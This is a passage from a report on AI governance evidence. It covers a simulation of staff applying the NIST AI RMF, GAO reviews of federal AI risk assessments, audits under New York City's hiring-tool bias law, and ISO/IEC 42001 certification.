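Each system had three hard cases: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group, and a workflow in which staff had gradually come to rely too much on the AI. The researchers generated five responses for each of the 24 combinations of four roles, two systems and three cases, for a total of 120. Every prompt supplied the AI RMF and asked the model to apply it, describe who had authority to act and state the limits of its answer. A language model then scored the responses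 using a fixed set of rules.

Two of the scores need explaining. *Structural fit* is how well the framework suits the system as people use it, including the staff and routines around the model. It has three parts:

- whether people agree on what the system is for and what counts as good performance
- whether actual use still matches that purpose closely enough for anyone to judge it
- whether the causes of risk, the evidence and the power to correct problems all fall within the part of the organisation under governance

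Each part scores from 0 to 2, and a response has full structural fit only if all three score 2.

*Governance translatability* is whether work under the framework can pass through the organisation and lead to a decision. Suppose the owner of the lender's memo system notices that underwriters now spend three minutes on a memo instead of six. The owner has to turn the framework's language into a task and know who is responsible for what. The credit manager, who sets the daily quota, then has to understand the owner's warning, and the manager's decision has to reach the underwriters as a lower quota. Each of these four steps also gets a score from 0 to 2, but the overall score is the lowest of the four, which is sensible because a well-written warning is useless if nobody can act on it. If the first three steps score 2 and the last scores 0, the overall score is 0, although the average would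 be 1.5.

The scorer also judged whether each response showed *governance value*, such as a clearer decision or a better way to correct a problem, and whether it described a plausible way to reduce risk.

### Results by role and by system

All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the role, putting the framework into local terms and identifying who was responsible. Scores differed when the work had to reach another level of the company. The table shows how many of the 30 responses for each role met the full standard.

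| Role | Useful to another level | Connected to authority | Governance value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise executive | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Line executive | 23 | 19 | 18 |
| Middle manager | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| System owner | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The people closest to a system often see a problem first, but they can't stop the system, pay for a repair or accept the risk, as executives can. Simons and Broniatowski don't conclude that executives reason better.

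The type of system made a large difference to structural fit and plausible risk reduction but almost none to governance value, which appeared in 27 of 60 responses for the risk model and 30 of 60 for the copilot. Each row below covers 20 responses.

| System and case | Full structural fit | Governance value | Plausible risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model, weak justification | 20 | 8 | 6 |
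| Risk model, lending disparity | 20 | 13 | 8 |
| Risk model, drift and over-reliance | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Copilot, weak justification | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Copilot, lending disparity | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Copilot, drift and over-reliance | 16 | 7 | 0 |

The risk model has scores, thresholds and validation results that staff can check and change. With the copilot, the risk may lie in what an underwriter notices or stops noticing, so it is harder to know what to correct. Lending disparities produced the most governance value for both systems, probably because fair-lending law already gives everyone a reason to act and someone to contact. Over-reliance on the copilot appeared in most responses, but none described a convincing way to reduce it.

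### Why simulated managers can't stand in for real ones

Some of these results follow from the scoring rules. A response counts as connected to authority if its warning reaches someone who can change something. An executive can do so by definition, so the rules partly determine the gap between executives and system owners. Simons and Broniatowski also report that no response reduced risk without strong governance translatability. But the rules define risk reduction as a further result of governance value, which appeared in exactly as many responses as strong translatability did for every role. The researchers warn against treating those two scores as independent findings.

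The simulation also left out exchanges between people. Each response was a single text, so no simulated executive received the middle manager's warning, ignored it or asked for better evidence. In a real company, the manager could phone the executive and might get a decision in five minutes. The manager might also say nothing because the last person who delayed a launch lost a bonus, an incentive that a language model doesn't face.

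Simons and Broniatowski argue that their test is conservative, because the simulated staff often failed despite knowing far more about the organisation than real staff usually do. This is not persuasive, because real managers could do better with advantages the simulated staff lacked, such as colleagues, informal influence and time to try again.

The difference between roles was far too large to be chance (p < 0.000001), but the test only compared GPT-5.5's responses to different prompts. Collecting more responses would describe GPT-5.5 more precisely without adding evidence about real middle managers. A language model also scored the responses, and its scores could reflect the same assumptions about how companies work. There were no human scores to compare them with.

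The researchers accept most of this. They write that they did not aim to predict how real people would behave, describe their scoring as unvalidated, and want to repeat the exercise with human teams, several raters and other industries. They criticise NIST's guidance, though an institute funded partly by NIST supported the work.

Their advice to NIST is useful even if the percentages aren't. They want the Playbook to state, for each activity, which decision it improves, who interprets the result, what authority is needed to act and what corrections are possible. For the planted-error trial at the lender, that would mean naming the manager who receives the result and the catch rate at which that manager must lower the quota. An auditor could then check whether the quota changed.

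### Whether adoption reduces harm

None of these surveys compared harm at organisations that had adopted the AI RMF with harm at similar organisations that hadn't. Simons and Broniatowski didn't measure harm either. Their "risk reduction" is a language model's assessment that a written plan could work, and the plan didn't lead to a fairer decision for any applicant. This evidence can't show whether adoption reduces incidents.

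The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* found that organisations with an AI governance committee were less likely to report an unclear mandate or a board that didn't understand AI. Survey results like this can mislead because they show fewer difficulties with governance but don't show whether there were fewer failures such as false refusals or leaked records. Organisations with committees also tend to have larger governance teams and more AI in use, so the committee may not be the cause of the difference.

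Counting incidents wouldn't answer the question on its own, because good governance makes people report more of them. Suppose the lender, whose underwriters reported only two of 30 memos with invented figures, adopts GOVERN 4.3 properly. If the number of such memos then fell to 20 and staff reported 18, the incident register would show nine times as many incidents even though the problem had shrunk by a third.

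Differences in how much AI organisations use can mislead in the same way. Schellman found that 78% of organisations with mature governance had AI agents in production, compared with 22% of those whose programmes were still developing. A comparison that doesn't adjust for this difference could make mature governance look dangerous.

A fair test would need an outcome that doesn't depend on the company's willingness to report it. The lender could choose six of its 12 high-risk systems at random, apply all of Map, Measure and Manage to them this year, and leave the other six on their existing controls until next year. People who didn't know which group a system was in would check a sample of decisions from all 12, before and after. With only six systems in each group, the test could detect only a large effect, so several lenders would need to run it and pool their results. They would also need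 to agree in advance on what counts as an error and how serious each kind is.

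## Findings of government auditors and of New York City's audit law

Government auditors can often request an organisation's records, while surveys rely on what organisations say they do. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has compared 17 of the government's AI risk assessments with a list of necessary steps. New York City requires employers to have some hiring software audited every year. Researchers have read the audits that employers posted, and state auditors have repeated part of the city's enforcement work.

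### GAO's accountability framework

GAO's *An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* (2021) appeared about a year and a half before NIST released the AI RMF. GAO developed it with the help of a forum of experts from government, industry and nonprofits. The framework gives auditors questions and procedures, grouped under four principles. The table lists GAO's aim for each principle, the closest part of the AI RMF and a question an auditor could ask the lender.

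| Principle | Aim | Closest part of the AI RMF | Question for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Processes to manage, operate and oversee AI | Govern | Who can stop the memo system? |
| Data | Good quality, reliable and representative data | Map and MEASURE 2 | How many of the 600 test files concern self-employed applicants? |
| Performance | Results that fit the program's objectives | MEASURE 2.3 and 2.5 | How often does a draft give a wrong reason? |
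| Monitoring | Reliability and relevance over time | MEASURE 2.4 and 3.1 | What did staff do after the last month with nine errors? |

GAO treats data as a separate principle, which suits auditors because they can examine the test files before they look at any score. If all 600 files came from branches in one city, the lender's 2.0% error rate would be weak evidence about its other customers. GAO's monitoring principle covers relevance as well as reliability. The memo system could keep the same error rate for three years and still become irrelevant if the lender moved to loans that don't need a memo.

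These are questions rather than criteria, so when GAO reviewed the risks of AI in infrastructure, it had to put the criteria together itself.

### Seventeen assessments without a risk level

An executive order of October 2023 gave nine federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, such as water, electricity and food supply. In January 2024, the agencies submitted 17 assessments to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), one for each of 16 sectors and one for elections.

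In *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, GAO (2024) drew six activities from federal policy and guidance, including NIST's, and asked experts to check the list. GAO staff then graded each activity in each risk assessment as fully, partially or not addressed.

| Activity | Fully addressed, out of 17 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | One of the other two didn't name its sources |
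| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | All but one left out likelihood |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | No measure of both likelihood and impact |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | One assessment had none |
| Match these to the risks | 0 | Ten didn't attempt it |

The agencies could describe what AI does and list remedies, but they hadn't worked out which risks were largest. Suppose an attack on a water company's AI-controlled pumps would cost $10 million, while each failure of its billing chatbot costs $100,000. The pumps rank first on impact alone. But if the attack is expected once in 1,000 years and the chatbot fails five times a year, the expected yearly loss is $10,000 for the pumps and $500,000 for the chatbot. The company might still protect the pumps first because bad water can make people ill, but it would know that the chatbot was likely to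 lose it more money.

The agencies blamed the short deadline and the lack of data on AI in their sectors. DHS was also at fault, because most agencies said they had followed its guidance and template, which left out likelihood, the level of risk and the matching of remedies to risks. The same three omissions kept every agency from full marks. With little time and a template to complete, the agencies did not fill these gaps themselves. This matters for the AI RMF because analysts who find an omission in NIST's text can't tell whether users fill it.

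One of the four conditions for auditability was not met, because the agencies didn't have a complete criterion when they did the work. The assessments existed, GAO could read them, and a second auditor could probably confirm that a document gives no likelihood. The middle grade, "partially addressed", is less useful because it would cover both an assessment with one element of an activity and an assessment with all but one. The public has less access than GAO, which withheld the names of the agencies and sectors behind each finding because the information could be sensitive.

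DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but it still didn't fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. DHS agreed to close the remaining gaps and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. That same month, a new executive order led to a review of infrastructure policy. The agencies were supposed to repeat their sector assessments every year, but DHS told GAO that nobody could develop them until the review ended. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in July 2026, with a new completion date of 31 March 2027.

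### Agencies that report on themselves

Federal agencies have firmer instructions for the AI they use themselves. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency has to:

- test the system before deployment
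- assess its likely impact
- monitor its performance and any harm in use
- train the people who operate it
- keep suitable human oversight
- offer affected people a way to appeal
- take account of feedback from users and the public

Most of these practices have a counterpart in Govern or Measure, but an agency can't choose which ones to follow, as a user of the AI RMF can. It had a year to document the practices, and it has to stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet them unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver with written reasons.

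The definition is the weak point for an auditor. If an agency decides that a program's output isn't a "principal basis" for its decisions, the minimum practices don't apply, so there is no waiver for anyone to read and dispute. To test that judgment, an auditor would need to know how staff reach their decisions, which the agency's AI inventory doesn't show. Agencies also write the inventories and waivers themselves, so these documents show only what an agency says about its compliance.

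New York City's inventory of its own AI has the same weakness. The city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (McDonough, City & State, 2026). The article also reports that in August 2026 the office of State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli, which audits state and local government, found that the city had only partially implemented recommendations from 2023 on how government should use AI. A year earlier, DiNapoli had found that the state government had no effective AI governance framework for its agencies.

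The city's technology office replied that its March 2026 report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean agencies bought more tools or reported more of the ones they had. The city could look for unreported tools in its purchasing records, as the lender's auditor did.

### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

New York City also regulates the AI that private employers use. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers "automated employment decision tools", which screen job applicants or assess employees for promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and a violation can cost $500 to $1,500 a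 day.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the lender uses a tool to decide which applicants for underwriting jobs get an interview. The tool selects 80 of 200 men (40%) and 51 of 150 women (34%). The impact ratio for women is 0.34 / 0.40, or 0.85. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample in place of the selection rate.

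US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb and doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so the lender could post a ratio of 0.5 and comply. MEASURE 2.11 doesn't set a minimum either.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also don't specify whether the auditor examines the tool alone, part of the hiring process or all of it. At the lender, this could change the result. If the interviewers, like the tool, select women at 0.85 times the rate for men, the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. That is below four-fifths, even though the ratio for the tool alone is above it.

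Auditors have had to fill such gaps themselves. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) bases its criteria partly on the law and partly on practitioners' own experience of testing algorithms. This is a reasonable way to start, but a firm with different experience could arrive at different criteria.

### A search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined what a job seeker would find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the documents the students found and removed irrelevant ones, such as diversity statements.

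| Employers | Number searched | With an audit | With a notice about the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not listing jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice that complied with the law as the researchers understood it. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emailed to applicants.

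The researchers list seven possible explanations for a missing document and do not conclude that 253 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city broke the law. The right-hand column covers what each explanation would mean legally.

| Explanation | Would it be a violation? |
|---|---|
| The employer doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
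| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the document somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the summary must be conspicuous |

The researchers call this "null compliance". An outsider can count the employers that comply, but can't count violations without knowing which employers the law covers. Anywhere from none to all of those 253 employers could be missing an audit that the law required.

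### Employers decide whether the law covers them

Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Job seekers don't know how an employer weighs these things.

If the lender gives the tool's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, the interview 30% and a written test 30%, the law covers the tool. If the lender changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, and never lets the score overrule anything else, the law no longer covers the tool, although the software is the same and may be just as biased. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, says employers can properly consider themselves exempt from the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

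Many employers seem to have reached that conclusion. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply, two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. That last reply may suggest that the law changes behaviour, though nobody knows whether the employer's human recruiters are any fairer than the tools.

An auditor with access to the lender's hiring records could test its claim about the weights. If recruiters interviewed the tool's top candidates in 98 of 100 cases, a stated weight of 33% would be hard to believe. But the recruiters might simply agree with the tool, so the auditor should look at cases where the interview or test result conflicted with the tool's. If the auditor can't get these records, the claim "the law doesn't apply to us" fails the condition of access, even if the criterion is clear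 and the evidence exists.

### What 116 posted audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every posted audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, from 31 organisations and 11 auditors, including audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

About 53% of the 116 audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* found only nine such ratios among 386, but most of the difference may come from counting audits rather than ratios. An audit can contain 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their 14 combinations. If each ratio had a 9 in 386 chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, 42% of such audits would have at least one below 0.8. The ratios aren't really independent, and the samples differ, but readers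 need to know whether a percentage refers to ratios or audits.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several, the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a is the number of known applicants in a group, s the number selected and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown, the group's selection rate lies between these limits:

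s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose another 50 people applied to the lender without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 51/200, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.85 to 0.64. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.26. Across the audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, compared with 28% if the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the others. The researchers acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely, but an auditor who sees only the posted figures can't rule it out.

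Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. The most selected group should have a ratio of exactly 1, and every other group should have a lower one. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to compare.

For example, suppose the lender's tool selects 40% of white applicants, 34% of Asian applicants and 80% of Native Hawaiian applicants (four of five people, about 1% of the total). An auditor who compares every group with the most selected one divides 34% by 80% and gets a ratio of 0.43 for Asian applicants. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. An auditor who does so divides 34% by 40% and gets 0.85. If that auditor still reports a ratio for Native Hawaiian applicants, it is 2. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether the same tool meets the four-fifths threshold.

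The data behind a ratio may not come from the employer that posted the audit. The law allows auditors to pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. One employer might reject everyone who scores below 80 while another accepts 60, so a pooled ratio may not describe either of them. Auditors may also use test data if there are too few real records. In some audits, they gave invented applicants random scores. Random scores don't depend on sex or race, so in a large sample such an audit will produce ratios near 1 whatever the real tool does.

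Employers or auditors sometimes posted a new audit at the old web address, overwriting the previous year's. One report vanished before Gerchick and colleagues had saved a proper copy, so they had to drop it. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The law requires employers to disclose the date they first used the tool, but the researchers couldn't find this date in 86% of the audits.

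People made broad claims despite these faults. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

### Audits that nobody posted

Employers have a reason to keep a bad result private. A posted ratio of 0.6 could help someone sue for discrimination, while the highest daily penalty under Local Law 144 adds up to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. *Null Compliance* argues that a company's lawyers might consider the penalty less risky than the lawsuit. It also reports that one employer removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, although the employer may have stopped using the tool.

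Two research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society, studied New York City's audit law in late 2023. Their paper, *Auditing Work* (2024), draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. Some audit workers said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit.

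Sixteen interviews can't establish how common this is, and auditors would gain business from stricter enforcement. But their accounts would explain why so few posted ratios are low. Suppose auditors examine 100 tools and find a serious disparity in 50. If employers post 30 of the audits that found no serious disparity and five of those that did, 14% of the posted audits will show one, although the true figure is 50%.

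The interviewees also said they had trouble getting the data they needed. The law places its duties on employers, but most employers lease their tools from a vendor, which holds the training data and controls the software. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from hiring records alone, but would usually need the vendor's cooperation to find out why the ratio is low. The lender has the same difficulty with its language model.

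### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, the State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's information and complaints line. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

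The city had relied mainly on complaints, received very few, and told the state auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But if three in four complaints don't reach the right office, and most applicants don't know that a tool rejected them, the city would receive few complaints whether or not employers complied.

In the most useful test, the Comptroller's auditors repeated the city staff's review of audits posted by 32 companies. City staff had found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and the way companies posted the results. If these 17 were at 17 different companies, including the one city staff had identified, the two teams agreed on 16 of the 32 companies. Their kappa would be 0.06, barely better than chance. The real figure may differ because one company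 could have several problems, and nobody has confirmed that all 17 are violations.

Poor procedure probably explains much of the gap. The city had a workbook for such reviews and technical experts in another department, but its staff used neither. Two reviewers who follow the same written steps might agree far more often. The city could test this by having two of its staff review the same 32 companies separately.

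Another weakness is that neither review covered an employer that had posted no audit, because the city took all 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers with posted audits.

The city agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It will track complaints, consult the technical experts, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It declined to study why it gets so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt expect firmer enforcement, but they work for a firm that sells these bias audits and would benefit from it.

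The city is now better able to investigate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget, more staff and a research division for complex, data-driven cases. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

More staff won't settle which employers the law covers. *Null Compliance* recommends defining a covered tool by what it does, such as ranking applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give the result. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish all the audits in one place and keep the old versions. With both changes, an employer that uses a ranking tool but has no audit in that collection would need to explain why.

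## Certification against management standards

No law requires the lender to have its AI governance certified, but a business partner might ask for a certificate. The lender can't get an official one for the AI RMF because NIST runs no certification scheme. A company that follows the framework can only declare that it does, which Dhiman calls "self-attested alignment". A consultant could review the lender against NIST's text and write a favourable letter, but the consultant would decide what counts as a pass.

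NIST's AI RMF would also be a poor basis for certification. A certifier needs requirements that every certified company must meet, but users of the framework choose among its 72 subcategories. Two lenders could both follow it and choose few of the same ones.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, contains requirements against which an organisation can be certified. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* names the AI RMF as the most comparable framework, but notes that the AI RMF lacks an internationally accepted certification. BSI, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, reports that 26% of organisations are taking steps to align with the standard. Far fewer may hold a certificate, since an organisation can align with the standard without hiring an auditor.

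### Clauses, controls and the statement of applicability

The standard covers a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records it uses to run its AI work. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The lender decides which parts of its business the management system covers (clause 4), and its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign roles (clause 5). The lender assesses risks and effects on people, and plans how to address them (clause 6). It provides trained staff (clause 7) and carries out the plans (clause 8). It then monitors the results, audits itself and has senior managers review the findings (clause 9), and corrects what went wrong (clause 10).

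Annex A adds 38 controls in nine groups, which AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) lists by title.

| Group | Controls | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy every year |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Record the data, tools and people behind the memo system |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Work out what a false reason does to an applicant |
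| A.6 System life cycle | 9 | Test before release and keep event logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Record where the test files came from |
| A.8 Information for others | 4 | Tell those affected about incidents |
| A.9 Use of AI | 3 | State what the memos are for |
| A.10 Suppliers and customers | 3 | Agree with the model's supplier who does what |

The lender doesn't have to adopt all 38. Under clause 6.1.3, a company works out which controls it needs for its risks, then compares them with Annex A "to verify that no necessary controls have been omitted", as Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* quotes it. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses and its reasons for leaving any out. Two certified lenders can therefore have different controls. As with the AI RMF, the limits on risk come from outside the standard. Dhiman notes that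 the standard leaves context, contracts or the law to define which risks are high or unacceptable.

### The audit and the three-year cycle

Certifiers of every kind of management system follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces both sets of requirements in a checklist for certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

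The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the certifier reviews the design of the management system, mostly from documents, and decides whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company has implemented the system and follows its own policies. The two stages roughly match the distinction between design and operating effectiveness. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and sample records, and they must state in their report that they relied on samples.

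Suppose the stage 2 auditors find that underwriters signed 12 of 60 sampled memos without opening the payslip. The auditors record a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a specific requirement. They are not allowed to suggest a solution, because that would be consulting. If they class the nonconformity as major, the certifier has to verify the correction before it grants the certificate, but for a minor one it only has to accept the lender's plan for correcting it. With a minor classification, the lender could receive its certificate while underwriters are still skipping the check.

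Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on certification. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year and a recertification audit before it expires. Surveillance audits don't have to cover the whole management system. If the language model's supplier releases an update every month, the lender could install a dozen versions between visits. The lender has to tell its certifier promptly about major changes to its management system, but it might not consider a new model version a major change.

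### Who checks the certifiers

An accreditation body assesses every year whether a certifier is competent and impartial. In the US, for example, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits the certifier Schellman. ANAB belongs to the International Accreditation Forum, and countries with a member in the forum recognise Schellman's certificates, according to AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*.

The accreditation body examines the certifier, the certifier examines the lender's management system, and the lender tests the memo system. Only the lender's test measures how often the memos give a false reason. If that test is bad, even perfect checks by the certifier and the accreditation body won't make its result more accurate.

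ISO/IEC 42006 makes some of these checks stricter. Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

It also addresses lack of access, which has hampered other AI audits. Before the audit, the certifier asks the company whether it will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or records of how well controls work. If the certifier can't audit the system adequately without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the company arranges access. This gives the certifier leverage, although the certifier still decides how much access is adequate.

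### Where the controls match Govern and Measure

NIST has matched every subcategory of the AI RMF with parts of the standard's final draft, though some matches are much closer than others.

| AI RMF outcome | NIST's match in ISO/IEC 42001 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 6.1: supplier risks | Allocating responsibilities; suppliers | Good |
| MEASURE 2.4: monitoring in production | Monitoring and measurement; event logs | Good |
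| GOVERN 1.6: inventory of AI systems | Documentation of data, tools, computing and staff | Poor |
| MEASURE 2.11: fairness and bias | Impacts on individuals, groups and society | Partial |

For monitoring, the standard may help an auditor more than the AI RMF does, because its control on event logs calls for the kind of record an auditor needs.

The inventory match fails because the crosswalk pairs a list of systems with a list of what each system uses. The lender could document the data, tools and staff for all 126 systems in its register and still not know about the 14 missing from it. A good certifier might notice the gap while checking the scope, but an auditor who relied on the crosswalk would test the wrong record.

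The lender could write a sensible impact assessment that says older applicants might suffer from more errors but doesn't compare error rates between age groups. Under MEASURE 2.11, the lender also has to evaluate the bias, for example by making that comparison.

The crosswalk also has some clerical errors. For human oversight, NIST lists control 3.2 as "Management review inputs", but that control covers AI roles and responsibilities. Anyone who copies the crosswalk into an audit plan should check the control numbers against the published standard.

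### What a certificate covers

Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models. Schellman carried out the audit and found no nonconformities, and the process took less than three months. The certificate doesn't cover all of IBM's AI work, and the audit examined how IBM manages Granite without testing the models themselves.

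Readers can't always tell from an announcement what a certificate covers. Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January that Schellman had certified its AI management system, but did not state which products were in scope. An Anthropic support article about commercial products such as Claude for Work lists the certification. To find the exact scope, a customer has to look up the certificate, which the company makes available separately.

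*Certificate No. 450027* (2026) is a short document that covers the use of AI in software development, consulting and internal work at Auditdata, a Danish company. It refers to version 02 of the statement of applicability, dated 12 March 2026, but doesn't reproduce it, so a customer who wants to know which controls Auditdata left out would have to ask for the statement. The on-site audit ended on 2 April, the certifier made its decision a week later, and the certificate runs until 8 April 2029. The certificate "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

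A certificate's scope can be narrow. A sample scope in ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025) covers one hosted platform for checking sales and marketing data, used only by certain managers in two teams. The lender could similarly certify its use of a tool that tidies up meeting notes and leave out the memo system. The rules in NABCB's checklist would then bar it from implying that the certificate covered lending. A supplier's certificate wouldn't extend to the lender. AWS, for example, tells customers that they are not certified by association.

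### Whether certified systems are safer

The usual argument for relying on certificates is that an audit shows that an organization runs a risk process, that running one uncovers serious risks, and that certified systems are therefore safer.

Audits provide evidence that an organization follows its process, at least for the sampled records and the chosen scope. They provide much weaker evidence that the process finds serious risks. Auditors could confirm that the lender's staff checked refusal memos every month and filed the results, but any single month's check would probably miss a doubling of the error rate.

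The argument also leaves out the step between finding a risk and reducing it. Suppose an AI system has ten serious faults. If the company's process finds six and managers pay to fix three, seven remain. Certification makes the system safer only if the company would otherwise have fixed fewer than three. An uncertified rival with better engineers might have fixed eight.

Studies of older management standards give the argument some support. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that served as a model for ISO 45001. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and that certification itself reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. Levine and Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that those that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 grew faster and were more likely to survive. Their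 injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

The safety result is the best evidence that a management standard can reduce harm. It may not carry over to AI, because managers can't learn from failures that nobody reports. An injured worker usually knows about the injury, and the employer has to record it, but a rejected applicant rarely knows if the stated reason for the rejection was false. Research also found that safer workplaces seek certification. A certificate that only identifies careful companies may help a customer choose between suppliers, but a regulator that wants to reduce harm needs certification to change what companies do.

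### Who pays the auditor, and who is qualified

The company pays the certifier, as employers in New York pay their bias auditors. Suppose the lender pays one certifier $40,000 for its AI certificate and $160,000 for certificates in other fields. An auditor who refuses the AI certificate could put $200,000 of business at risk. Such long relationships are common, and Gauthier and Leist write that Schellman has helped IBM meet several compliance objectives. That is a reason to want more evidence than a count of zero nonconformities, though it doesn't show that the audit of Granite was lenient.

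Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the improvement may not be due to payment alone. Leniency would be harder to detect in a management-system audit, because classifying a nonconformity as major or minor is a judgment that can't be checked by repeating a measurement.

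Experienced auditors also seem to be scarce. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a team leader should have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but during a transition period that runs into 2027, three information security audits are enough. The lender's lead auditor could therefore know information security well but never have worked on an AI management system audit. Certificates from before July 2025, including Anthropic's, predate the AI-specific rules, although the general rules for certifiers already applied.

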